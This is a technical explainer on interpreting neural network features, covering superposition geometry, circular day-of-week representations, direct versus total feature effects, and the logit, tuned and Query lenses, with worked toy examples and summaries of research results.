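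### What the ReLU and the bias remove

The heatmap shows WᵀW, before the bias and the ReLU. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five sums are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the largest interference in the heatmap causes no error, but the interference of 0.31 remains.

A bias of b = −0.31 on every output reduces the outputs of feature 1's neighbours to zero, but it also reduces feature 1's own output to 0.69. Longer arrows can make up for this. If every arrow has a length of 1.20, a feature contributes 1.45 to its own output and 0.45 to each neighbour's, so a bias of −0.45 leaves outputs of exactly 1 and 0.

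This works only for a feature with an activation of 1. At an activation of 0.5, the feature's own output is 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.28, which is too low, and at activations below about 0.31 the output is zero. Removing all the interference would therefore damage weak activations. The trained networks use only a slight negative bias and adjust the length of the arrows to compensate. According to Elhage and colleagues, this is why the points of the pentagon do not lie exactly on a circle of radius one.

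The ReLU is less helpful when two features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have a value of 1, their rows add up to 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. Without a bias, the strongest output is for feature 2, which is absent, because the arrows for 1 and 3 add up to a vector that points along the arrow for 2. Negative interference between features 1 and 3 almost cancels both. However, at an activation rate of 5%, two or more of the five features are active on only about 2% of inputs.

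### Why arrows end up next to each other

Neighbouring features interfere less harmfully. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the sums are 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5. After the ReLU, outputs 1 and 2 are somewhat too high, and the other three are correctly zero.

Compass plots help to explain how trained networks arrange features that are not independent. Elhage and colleagues found that a network tends to make features that often occur together perpendicular, or places them close together if there isn't enough room. Features that rarely occur together tend to point in opposite directions. For example, with three pairs of sparse features in two dimensions, where the features in each pair occur together, the tips of the six arrows form a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features become less sparse, each pair merges into a single arrow.

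Two arrows can be close together without representing similar things. In these networks, the features have no meaning beyond how often they occur and which other features they occur with, yet they form clusters and opposites. In a real network, features for "fur" and "ears" might be close because they occur together in pictures of animals.

The frequency of a feature also affects the angles. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features more common, the other arrows moved away from it. When they made it less common, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed into two pairs of opposite arrows, and the fifth arrow had zero length. The network no longer represented that feature, although it still occurred in the data.

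Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss, because training in two dimensions often settled on worse arrangements. The clean shapes in these plots are therefore the best solutions found, and a single training run would usually not produce them.

### Flattening a larger space

Arrow plots are exact only if the hidden space has two dimensions. In a larger space, an analyst has to project the arrows onto a chosen plane, which can change the angles between them. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are perpendicular, but both become (1, 0) when the third coordinate is removed, so two features with no interference look identical on the plot.

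A projection can also produce a pentagon when there is no superposition. Suppose five features in a five-dimensional space each have their own coordinate, so all five are perpendicular. Projected onto a suitable plane, they form a regular pentagon with arrows of length 0.63. Rescaling the arrows to length one would make the plot identical to the superposition pentagon, although the true dot products between different features are 0 instead of 0.31 and −0.81. A heatmap of the dot products in the full space would show the difference.

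Maps of large SAEs often use UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other on a plane but does not preserve angles or straight lines. The direction of a point from the centre therefore does not indicate what the feature does to the outputs. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that such maps can show the overall organisation of the features but often introduce compression artifacts and misleading neighbourhoods. They recommend starting from selected concepts and exploring the related SAE features instead of plotting every feature at once.

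### Days of the week as a circle

Separate arrows are sometimes the wrong way to show features, even when a plane is the right space for them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, a larger language model, represent the days of the week in order around a circle. The months of the year form another circle.

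Seven arrows at equal angles, one for each day of the week, would look much like a superposition polygon with seven features. In the toy model, each arrow is a feature with its own activation and any combination can occur, whereas the seven days on the circle are values of one two-dimensional feature. Adding features 1 and 3 of the pentagon wrongly produced feature 2, but a point between two days on the circle can represent an intermediate time. Engels and colleagues report that the circle in Mistral 7B reflects a continuous notion of time.

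Representing such a circle requires two directions. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, and an analyst measures only how far each point lies along the Monday direction. Monday gets 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62 because they are equally far from Monday on either side, so this measurement cannot tell them apart.

Engels and colleagues call a feature like this irreducible. They define a two-dimensional feature as reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two independent features, or into features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and separate directions for each dog breed an example of the second. Real data rarely fit either description exactly, so the researchers measured how close each candidate came. The circles for days, months and years were among the least reducible candidates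 in GPT-2.

This test matters because Engels and colleagues had chosen the most circular-looking views for their plots. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. The circles usually appear in the second and third directions. The first direction measures intensity, which appears in the two-dimensional plot as distance from the centre, so they describe the whole shape as closer to a cone than a circle.

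They also tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles, by changing the circular representations while the models did arithmetic with days and months, where counting past Sunday leads back to Monday. The results indicated that the models calculate with the circles. The features are still linear in the sense that they lie in a flat, low-dimensional part of the activation space, but that part has more than one dimension.

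An SAE splits a circle into multiple features. Two decoder vectors could span the plane, but both would have to be active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The SAE is more likely to learn many decoder vectors that point to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar decoder vectors and rebuilding the activations from one group at a time. A reader who sees the logit weights for just one of those vectors might take it for a "Monday" feature and see no sign that it belongs to a circle.

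## Direct effects and effects through later layers

For a feature with activation f and decoder vector d, the direct effect on the logits is f × (W_U · d) / s. This leaves out the responses of later layers, which can outweigh it. To include them, let y(h) be the logits that the network produces when the residual stream at the feature's layer is h and all later layers run. Then

total effect = y(h) − y(h − f × d)

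The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

The coin network has a clear example. Removing the coin feature on a coin board changes the logits for left, up and right from 2.8, 1.8 and 0.2 to 2, 3 and 1, which gives these effects:

| Effect of the coin feature | Left | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Indirect | 0.8 | −3.6 | −2.0 |
| Total | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

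The feature's direct effect favours up over left by 2.4, but its total effect favours left over up by 2. The indirect effect includes layer 2's response and a change of scale. The scale changes because the normalisation divides by 5 with the feature and by 1 without it.

### When the sign depends on the input

Suppose a network has no normalisation, which simplifies the arithmetic. A feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 directly to the logit for left, and it also causes a later unit to subtract 3 from the same logit. The feature's total effect is 1 − 3 = −2, so removing it raises the logit by 2 even though its logit weight is positive.

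Now suppose the later unit responds only when the feature exceeds a threshold T, which depends on the rest of the input:

logit for left = f − 3 × ReLU(f − T)

If T is 0, the total effect at f = 1 is still −2. If T is 2, the unit stays inactive and the total effect is +1. The decoder vector and the logit weights are the same in both cases. A threshold like this could also explain why feature 63 in the Ms. Pac-Man network favours moving up in one situation and not in another.

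### Ways to measure the total effect

Experimenters can remove a feature, replace it with its average, raise it, or calculate how the logits respond to a tiny change in it. In the threshold network these methods give different answers, even about the sign. The table assumes that the feature's activation is 1 on the current input and 0.5 on average:

| Measurement | T = 0 | T = 0.8 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
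| Direct effect | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Logit with the feature, minus logit with it set to zero | −2 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Logit with the feature, minus logit with it set to its average | −1 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Gradient at f = 1 (change in the logit per unit of f) | −2 | −2 | +1 |
| Change in the logit when f rises from 1 to 5 | −8 | −8 | −5 |

In the middle column, the feature raises the logit compared with having no feature, but increasing it slightly would lower the logit. In the last column, removal and the gradient both indicate that the feature favours left, yet raising it to 5 has the opposite effect because it crosses the threshold. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang et al., 2026) describes the difference geometrically. On a graph of the logit against the activation, the gradient is the slope at one point, whereas removing or raising the feature compares two points that may be far apart.

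Setting the feature to zero suits questions about what it contributed on this input, and raising it suits questions about what steering with it would do. Raising it may produce activations that never occur naturally, and setting it to zero can understate its importance if other components compensate.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. If the experimenter copies only the feature, this is another comparison between two values of f. Copying the whole residual vector changes the other features too, and with them the threshold. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* measures patching with a normalised score:

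restoration = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the correct answer's logit minus the average logit of its main rivals. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 in the clean run and trails by 1 in the corrupted run, a difference of 3. If copying one clean activation into the corrupted run gives it a lead of 0.5, the activation has restored 1.5 of that difference, so the restoration score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. A negative score means the copied activation made the answer worse.

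An SAE doesn't reconstruct activations perfectly, so comparing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks one feature mixes the feature's effect with the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two reconstructions that differ only in that feature. Another solution is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit. Hoang and colleagues subtract the logits with the feature from those without it, so a positive number in their results means that the feature was lowering the logit.

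Path patching measures a component's direct effect by changing only what it sends straight to the output step. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared path patching with logit-lens readings of neurons in GPT-2's MLP 10, and the results matched except in magnitude. The agreement supports using the projection to measure direct effects, but both methods leave out any response from the layers between the component and the output.

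### One feature, many effects

Hoang and colleagues measured how much a feature's total effect varies by removing it in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the logits. They used SAEs with about 65,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If a feature always changed the logits in the same direction, the changes would have an average cosine similarity of 1. Few features came close to 1 in any of the three SAE designs.

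How much the effects varied depended on the task. Features involved in recalling which country a city is in often had effects confined to a few directions, though seldom to just one. Features for following patterns in the prompt had more scattered effects. In one such task, a sequence of random words is repeated, and the model has to copy the word that followed it the first time. A feature that helps with this has to promote a different word in each prompt, so its effects should vary.

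These features were still important. In a task where the prompt assigns arbitrary labels to groups of words, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Lists of top tokens would not have described what the nine features do.

Other researchers have found that what activates a feature often differs in meaning from what the feature does to the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) used an AI agent to interpret SAE features both by what activates them and by what changes when someone intervenes on them. For 70.7% of the features with reliable interpretations of both kinds, the two interpretations were not equivalent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) applied the logit lens to decoder vectors and treated the top 20 tokens as a faithful explanation of a feature's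 role. According to Hoang and colleagues, it also distinguished features that mainly capture patterns in the input from features with an understandable effect on the output. The token list is a much better guide to the second kind.

### Function vectors and the logit lens

A vector can steer a model towards correct answers without promoting those answers directly. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested this with function vectors, which represent a task such as "give the past tense". Nadaf made each vector by averaging a model's activations on prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt.

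The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities, plurals and first letters. It used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, which gives 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens succeeded if, at its best layer, the correct token was in the top ten more than 10% of the time:

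| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

In the base version of Llama, adding a capital-city vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, while the lens found the correct capital in at most 5.6% of cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned version, the figures were 96% and 4.7%. Nadaf had instead expected the lens to read answers that steering could not produce. The paper states that steering matched or beat the lens for every task on every model, but its table contains three exceptions.

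The size of these gaps is doubtful because the two methods were scored differently. On most tasks, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, while the lens counted as correct only if the answer's first token was immediately in the top ten. Single-letter answers are also easy to match by accident.

The lens readings after steering make this problem worse. For capital cities in the base version of Llama, the correct token was in the lens's top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's real output. If Nadaf included that layer, as in the unsteered readings, the steered model seldom had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. Its 88% accuracy must then have come largely from answers later in the generated text, or from a mismatch in how the scoring identified tokens. In either case, the result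 does not show that the answer was hidden from the lens.

Projecting the function vectors themselves gives better evidence. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and English–Spanish translation had steering accuracies above 90%, but their top 50 tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of the top tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. A fixed vector has the same direct effect on the token ranking for every prompt, so it can't directly promote "walked" when the prompt word is "walk" and "sang" when it is "sing". Later layers have to combine the vector with the word in the prompt.

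Nadaf also checked whether other decoders could find the answers in the ten cases where only steering worked. A small nonlinear classifier recovered the answer in five of them. Nadaf did not count its results for object colours as successes. The correct colour was in its top ten 82–88% of the time on every model, but an identical classifier trained on shuffled labels did at least as well, because guessing common colours was enough.

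### A count that later layers override

Conversely, information can be easy to read in early layers but have little influence on the answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, with correct answers of 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma usually answered "1", while Llama spread its answers across the three numbers.

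Linear probes could still read the correct count from the activations at the end of the word, with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. This held even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer, so some of the information had been lost on the way.

The paper then used the logit lens to follow the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the correct one. The gap widened sharply in the last layers:

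| Component | Increase in the gap, Qwen2.5-3B | Increase in the gap, LLaMA3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP of the second-to-last layer | 4 points | Negligible |
| Attention in the last layer | 9 points | 0.2 points |
| MLP in the last layer | 8 points | 7.5 points |

For the last MLP, this is a measurement of the total effect, because no later layer can respond to it.

"Suppression" may still be too strong a word. The samples include only wrong answers, so the gap must be positive at the end. The gap can also widen while the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if the correct answer's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.3 and the wrong one's from 0.01 to 0.6, the gap grows from 0 to 0.3. Early readings often show little probability on any number, so some widening is likely as probability concentrates on one digit. The logit difference between the two answers would be a better test.

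Patching gives weak evidence of suppression. Copying in the clean output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the answer worse, with a restoration score of about −0.10 to −0.15. No single attention layer strongly improved the answer, which suggests that many components carry the count to the end of the prompt. The larger models tested, with 7–9 billion parameters, had the same problems.

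### Check features in ChessGPT

A feature can also classify its input perfectly without affecting the prediction of interest. ChessGPT is an eight-layer transformer that reads chess games in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predicts the next character. An SAE on the stream after layer 6 has 4,096 features, and earlier researchers had found that 30 of them perfectly classified whether the player to move was in check. Kutasov and Steinberg, in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, investigated whether the network uses these 30 features to choose a move.

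Almost half of the SAE's features were mainly active at one part of the notation, such as after the "x" that marks a capture or after a full stop, where White's move begins. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore believe that many of the 30 features don't affect the prediction after a full stop, but they did not confirm this by removing each one.

Raising all 30 together to 30% of their maximum activations greatly increased the logit for "K", the character that begins a king move, whether or not the player was in check. The group can therefore make the network act as if there were a check. But the edit also raised the logits for characters that are not valid at that point, probably because it activated features meant for other parts of the notation.

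In another test, Kutasov and Steinberg removed the "+" that marks a check. The "+" is redundant, since the moves already determine whether the king is under attack, and the network predicts it correctly about 97% of the time. Without the "+", the 30 features almost never became active. The share of legal moves fell from about 100% to 60%, a smaller drop than Kutasov and Steinberg expected from a network that had failed to detect the check. Some information about the check must have reached the output without those features. The project took five days, and Kutasov and Steinberg warn of possible bugs.

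### Adding and removing maze connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) had a more precise way to check whether an edit worked. They trained transformers to solve mazes described as text. The input lists every pair of connected squares, with a semicolon after each pair, and then gives the start and the goal. The network then writes out the path. If an edit adds a connection to the network's internal representation of the maze, the experimenter can work out the correct path for the altered maze and compare it with the network's answer.

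Stan and Terry are two networks with six layers and about 19 million parameters each. SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer contained features for individual connections. Terry used one feature per connection, while Stan used one for the specific connection and another shared by all connections.

The researchers added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. Adding connections changed the path as intended more often than removing them did. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, even though the edit left out the shared feature.

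All of Stan's removal tests failed, but they required mazes with one more connection than any in its training data, and Stan could not solve inputs of that length. The failures are therefore not evidence about its features, and only Terry allows a fair comparison between adding and removing.

Even for Terry, the two edits differ in size. Adding a connection sets a high value at dozens of semicolons, while removing one changes little except at the semicolon where the feature was active. The removed connection also remains in the input text, so later layers may still be able to use it. The result shows that the features can control the path, but a weak effect from removal doesn't show that they are unused.

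### Query Lens

Intervening on thousands of features is slow, and the plain projection misses every indirect effect. Query Lens is a compromise that estimates the total effect with a gradient. Each later attention or MLP block k has a matrix J_k, its Jacobian, which gives the block's response to a small change in its input. The skip connection also passes the original change along, so together they multiply it by I + J_k, where I is the identity matrix. The output scores for a feature are

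value scores = W_U · (I + J_last) · … · (I + J_next) · d

If we keep only I from each bracket, we get the plain projection, apart from normalisation. In the example where a later unit subtracts 3, J is −3 and the bracket is 1 − 3 = −2, as it should be. With a threshold of 2, J is zero at f = 1 and the bracket is +1.

Query Lens also examines a feature's inputs by tracing its SAE encoder vector backwards through the earlier layers to the embedding. It then scores each token by how much substituting it for the current one would raise the feature's activation. Lee and colleagues call the encoder vector the "key" and the decoder vector the "value".

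They tested it on four small language models. The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in the method's top 25. For the output score, they raised the feature after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in rank. The score is the share of those tokens in the method's top 25. In the table, the plain input scores use the encoder vector, and the plain output scores use the decoder vector:

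| Model | Input score, plain | Input score, Query Lens | Output score, plain | Output score, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Input scores improve by a large amount, but output scores improve only modestly, and their confidence intervals overlap for the last two models. Even the best output list misses about 85% of the tokens that the feature promotes most. This may be partly because the test raises features substantially, while the gradient describes only a tiny change.

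The benefit also depends on depth. For another SAE on Gemma-3-1B, Lee and colleagues compared the plain projection and the full formula with an intermediate version. It includes each later block's response to the feature, but not the blocks' responses to one another:

| Layer of the feature | Plain projection | Intermediate version | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
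| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

The plain projection works better than the Jacobian-based estimate near the output. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that the Jacobians vary with the context, which makes the estimate noisier, while at layer 22 there is little indirect effect to capture. How to average such derivatives over many contexts is also a central question for the Jacobian lens.

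Lee and colleagues propose that each later layer reads features through its own small subspace. They fitted linear maps from features to later layers' responses in GPT-2 small. Maps to the same later layer had an average overlap of 0.57, compared with 0.15 for maps to different layers. This is only indirect evidence, because the overlap compares the directions in which layers respond, and a layer could respond in a consistent set of directions without reading from a consistent set.

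The lists from Query Lens also look more coherent. For one GPT-2 feature, the plain projection gives "resil", "soDeliveryDate" and "Haram", while Query Lens gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". GPT-5-nano rated the lists for coherence from 0 to 10, and the average for GPT-2's output lists was 4.9 with the plain projection and 6.0 with Query Lens.

### Readable features in random networks

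Coherence alone is weak evidence that a feature matters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language.

For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from the text that activated them. It then used each description to judge which marked tokens activated the feature. In many settings, especially the larger models, its scores were similar for trained and random networks. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token received a new random embedding every time it appeared.

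A random network can have readable features because its input already has structure. The word "north" has the same embedding each time it occurs, and skip connections carry that embedding forward, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on "north". The description "active on the word north" would be accurate, but the network would not have learned to do anything with the word.

In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on a random copy of the network as a routine check, but they do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained networks.

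This check concerns descriptions of what activates a feature, so it doesn't directly test logit weights or Query Lens output lists. But the same caution applies to any feature that is easy to describe, because its effect on the trained network's predictions needs a separate test, such as removing the feature. The comparison gives clearer results for small networks. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues' scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In an earlier study of chess transformers, SAEs also recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

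## Changes of coordinates between layers, and the tuned lens

Projecting an early vector can mislead because later layers can add to a feature's direct effect or reverse it. It can also mislead because an early layer may hold its information along directions that the output matrix does not use. The projection then gives a wrong reading even if the layer already contains everything the network needs for its answer.

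### Rotating the coin network

Suppose layer 1 of the coin network turns the residual stream by 90° anticlockwise after adding its (0, 6), so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). Layer 2 turns the vector back and then works as before. Here are both versions, with probabilities in the order left, up, right:

| | Coin on the left | No coin |
|---|---|---|
| Stream after layer 1, original | (1, 7) | (1, 1) |
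| Stream after layer 1, rotated | (−7, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Lens reading after layer 1, original | 0.06, 0.78, 0.16 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| Lens reading after layer 1, rotated | 0.04, 0.22, 0.74 | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Final output, both versions | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

The two versions have identical final outputs, but the lens reading on a coin board changes from up to right, a move that neither version ever makes. The reading still correctly predicts that the network would go right without layer 2. However, it misrepresents the information in the layer being read, which is the same in both versions.

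A clockwise turn would be harder to notice. On a coin board, the reading would be left, at 0.82, which matches the final move and could be mistaken for an early decision. On an empty board, the reading would also be left, at 0.91, but the network goes up.

Because of the skip connection, the layers have to make larger updates to produce these turns. To reach (−7, 1) on a coin board, layer 1 has to add (−8, 0) instead of (0, 6), and layer 2 then has to add (14, 0) instead of (6, −6).

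Rotating the entire network, including the output matrix, does no harm, as Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* for transformers with RMSNorm. The lens readings stay the same too, because the rotation Q cancels:

(W_U Qᵀ) · norm(Q h) = W_U · norm(h)

The lens goes wrong only when a layer's coordinates turn relative to the output matrix.

### How much trained networks turn

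Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured such turns in 12-layer transformers about the size of GPT-2 small. The directions for a whole set of concepts turned together by about 29° from one layer to the next. Oskin fitted one rotation per step to ordinary token vectors, without using the concepts. These rotations predicted the concepts' new directions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming no movement.

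Middle-layer coordinates seem largely arbitrary. Two networks that started from different random weights represented concepts in coordinate frames about 90° apart, even after Oskin aligned their output directions. Oskin also trained networks with a fixed rotation inserted partway through, much like the one in the coin network, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine similarity was 0.285, and 15.4% of cases were below 0.1, meaning the two directions were almost perpendicular. The average depends partly on how the method divides the layers, since a direction can change less over fewer layers.

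A poor early reading does not prove that the coordinates turned, however, because the network may not have computed the answer yet. In Oskin's networks, the turning was mostly among directions that contribute little to the logits, and the answer arrived separately. Between layers 8 and 11, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change, and the vectors grew to 1.74 times their length, which a rotation cannot cause. The final top token moved into first place to stay at layer 9.2 on average, and at 39% of positions this happened only in the last layer. So in these networks, correcting the coordinates would not make the answers appear much earlier than they do with the plain lens unless the correction also predicted what later layers would add.

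### The failures measured in 2023

Belrose and colleagues found the plain lens unreliable on several language models of the time. They gave GPT-Neo-2.7B part of the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", and the lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, even though they used the variant that keeps the model's last layer.

The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM and OPT-125M. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token instead of a plausible next one. In models that share one matrix between the embedding and the output step, this could happen because the layer's vector still resembles the input token's embedding. Models with two separate matrices should behave differently, because *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely perpendicular in such models.

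Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens favours some tokens in general. They averaged each token's probability over all positions, once for the final output (p) and once for the lens reading at layer l (q_l), and compared the averages:

bias = sum over tokens v of p(v) × log₂(p(v) / q_l(v))

For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two language models of very different sizes.

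The coin network has a bias too. If half of all boards have a coin, the final probabilities average 0.47 for left, 0.46 for up and 0.07 for right. The lens readings after layer 1 average 0.15, 0.72 and 0.12, a bias of 0.41 bits. Someone who knew this could predict, before seeing the board, that left would probably be higher in the next reading. Belrose and colleagues conclude that a series of lens readings does not represent beliefs that respond to evidence, because a rational belief should not move in a predictable direction.

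Belrose and colleagues traced the logit lens's errors to two causes. The lens arbitrarily sets the later layers' contribution to zero, and the coordinates drift between layers. They compared the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and found that the matrices were less similar the farther apart the layers were. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison, but the drift remained when they removed these coordinates.

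### A learned map for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both causes by adding a learned step before the normalisation:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates of layer l. The offset b_l is a fixed vector that stands in for the average contribution of the later layers. Training leaves the network itself unchanged and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise

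loss = average over positions of [sum over v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q_l(v))]

Here p is the network's final distribution at one position and q_l is the tuned-lens reading at the same position. The formula resembles the one for bias, but it compares the distributions at each position before averaging, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel.

The lens is trained to match the network's own output, not the true next token. A known problem with probes is that they can learn facts the network does not use in its predictions, and this target does not reward the lens for doing so. A_l starts as the identity matrix and b_l at zero, so before training the lens is identical to the logit lens.

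A map also has far fewer entries to learn than a new output matrix. For the largest GPT-2, A_l has 1,600 × 1,600 = 2.56 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues could train the maps for all of a model's layers in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

The same map gives corrected logit weights for a single feature. Removing a feature with activation f and decoder vector d subtracts f × A_l d from the input to the normalisation, so the corrected weights are W_U A_l d. The offset cancels because it is the same with and without the feature.

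### Where the tuned lens did better, and where it did not

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the plain lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its predictions were better in every model family Belrose and colleagues tested, including BLOOM and OPT. The maps also worked on related models. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B did almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

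To test whether the lens relies on the same directions as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens reading most. They then removed each direction from the model's activations. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

In some applications the plain lens did as well as the tuned lens or better. One test used the readings across layers to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a prompt. Scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the tuned lens scored 0.62 and 0.64 with two detection algorithms, while the plain lens scored 0.75 and 0.70. A simpler detector that used the activations of one middle layer, without a lens, matched or beat the tuned lens on eight of the nine tasks tested.

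Another test checked whether questions on which the model's prediction settles in late layers are also learned late in training. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens on eight of 11 tasks and with the plain lens on the other three (MNLI, RTE and WinoGrande).

The results for weight vectors matter more for reading features. Belrose and colleagues projected various vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model and scored how similar each vector's top tokens were to one another. For neurons' output vectors, the score rose from 0.080 with the plain lens to 0.163 with the tuned lens. But the score for random vectors also rose, from 0.069 to 0.153, so the advantage over random shrank slightly. Belrose and colleagues state that this advantage was consistently larger with the tuned lens, but their table shows this for only five of eight kinds of vector. Scores may rise even for random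 vectors because the offset adds the same related tokens to every list. In preliminary tests on larger models, both lenses did poorly.

The tuned lens has also had mixed results on images. *LatentLens* (2026) trained it on the visual tokens of four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The tuned lens beat the plain lens by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three.

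In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) applied both lenses to a 12-layer transformer whose units behave like logical conditions. In the middle layers, a learned lens raised decoding accuracy from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36. The share of feed-forward units whose outputs had a nameable theme rose from 38.7% to 65.3%, but the second figure counts a unit if either lens gives a theme, so it could not have been lower than the first. The learned lens made some units less readable. According to Oskin, units in the same layer can use different coordinates, so one map per layer does not suit them all.

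For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", the tuned lens showed relevant words about six layers earlier than the plain lens, including "opposite" at layer 5. This comparison favours the tuned lens because Oskin read the plain lens only at the last position but chose the most relevant position for each tuned reading.

### Reading the layer or predicting the answer

The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, whatever the layer itself contains. In the original coin network, the stream after layer 1 is (1, 7) or (1, 1), and the final stream is (7, 1) or (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates turns each layer 1 stream into the corresponding final stream exactly, so the tuned lens can reach a loss of zero with a swap matrix and no offset. On a coin board, its reading after layer 1 is then left, at 0.69, because the lens itself has made the change that layer 2 makes.

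In the rotated version, a matrix that changes the sign of the first coordinate does the same. The rotation therefore doesn't distort the tuned lens's output, but that output also doesn't show that layer 2 still has anything to compute. Undoing only the rotation would have given "up", at 0.78.

The tuned lens can still skip a step when the correlation between important directions is high, like the 0.89 in Pythia. In the coin network, removing the coin feature changes both the tuned reading and the real output from left to up, so the lens passes this test perfectly even though it skips a step.

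*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this skipping in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One question required the model to identify Mars before giving its colour. The top token in the tuned lens was "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The plain lens was unreadable until much later, but it then showed "Mars" before "red".

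They also found a simpler problem in the first third of the model, where the plain lens lacked an offset that is the same for every input. The direction that raises a given token's score was similar in the two lenses, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but their readings disagreed strongly. When they removed the tuned lens's offset, b_l, the disagreement almost vanished. The matrix A_l therefore did almost nothing in these layers, and the better predictions came from b_l alone.

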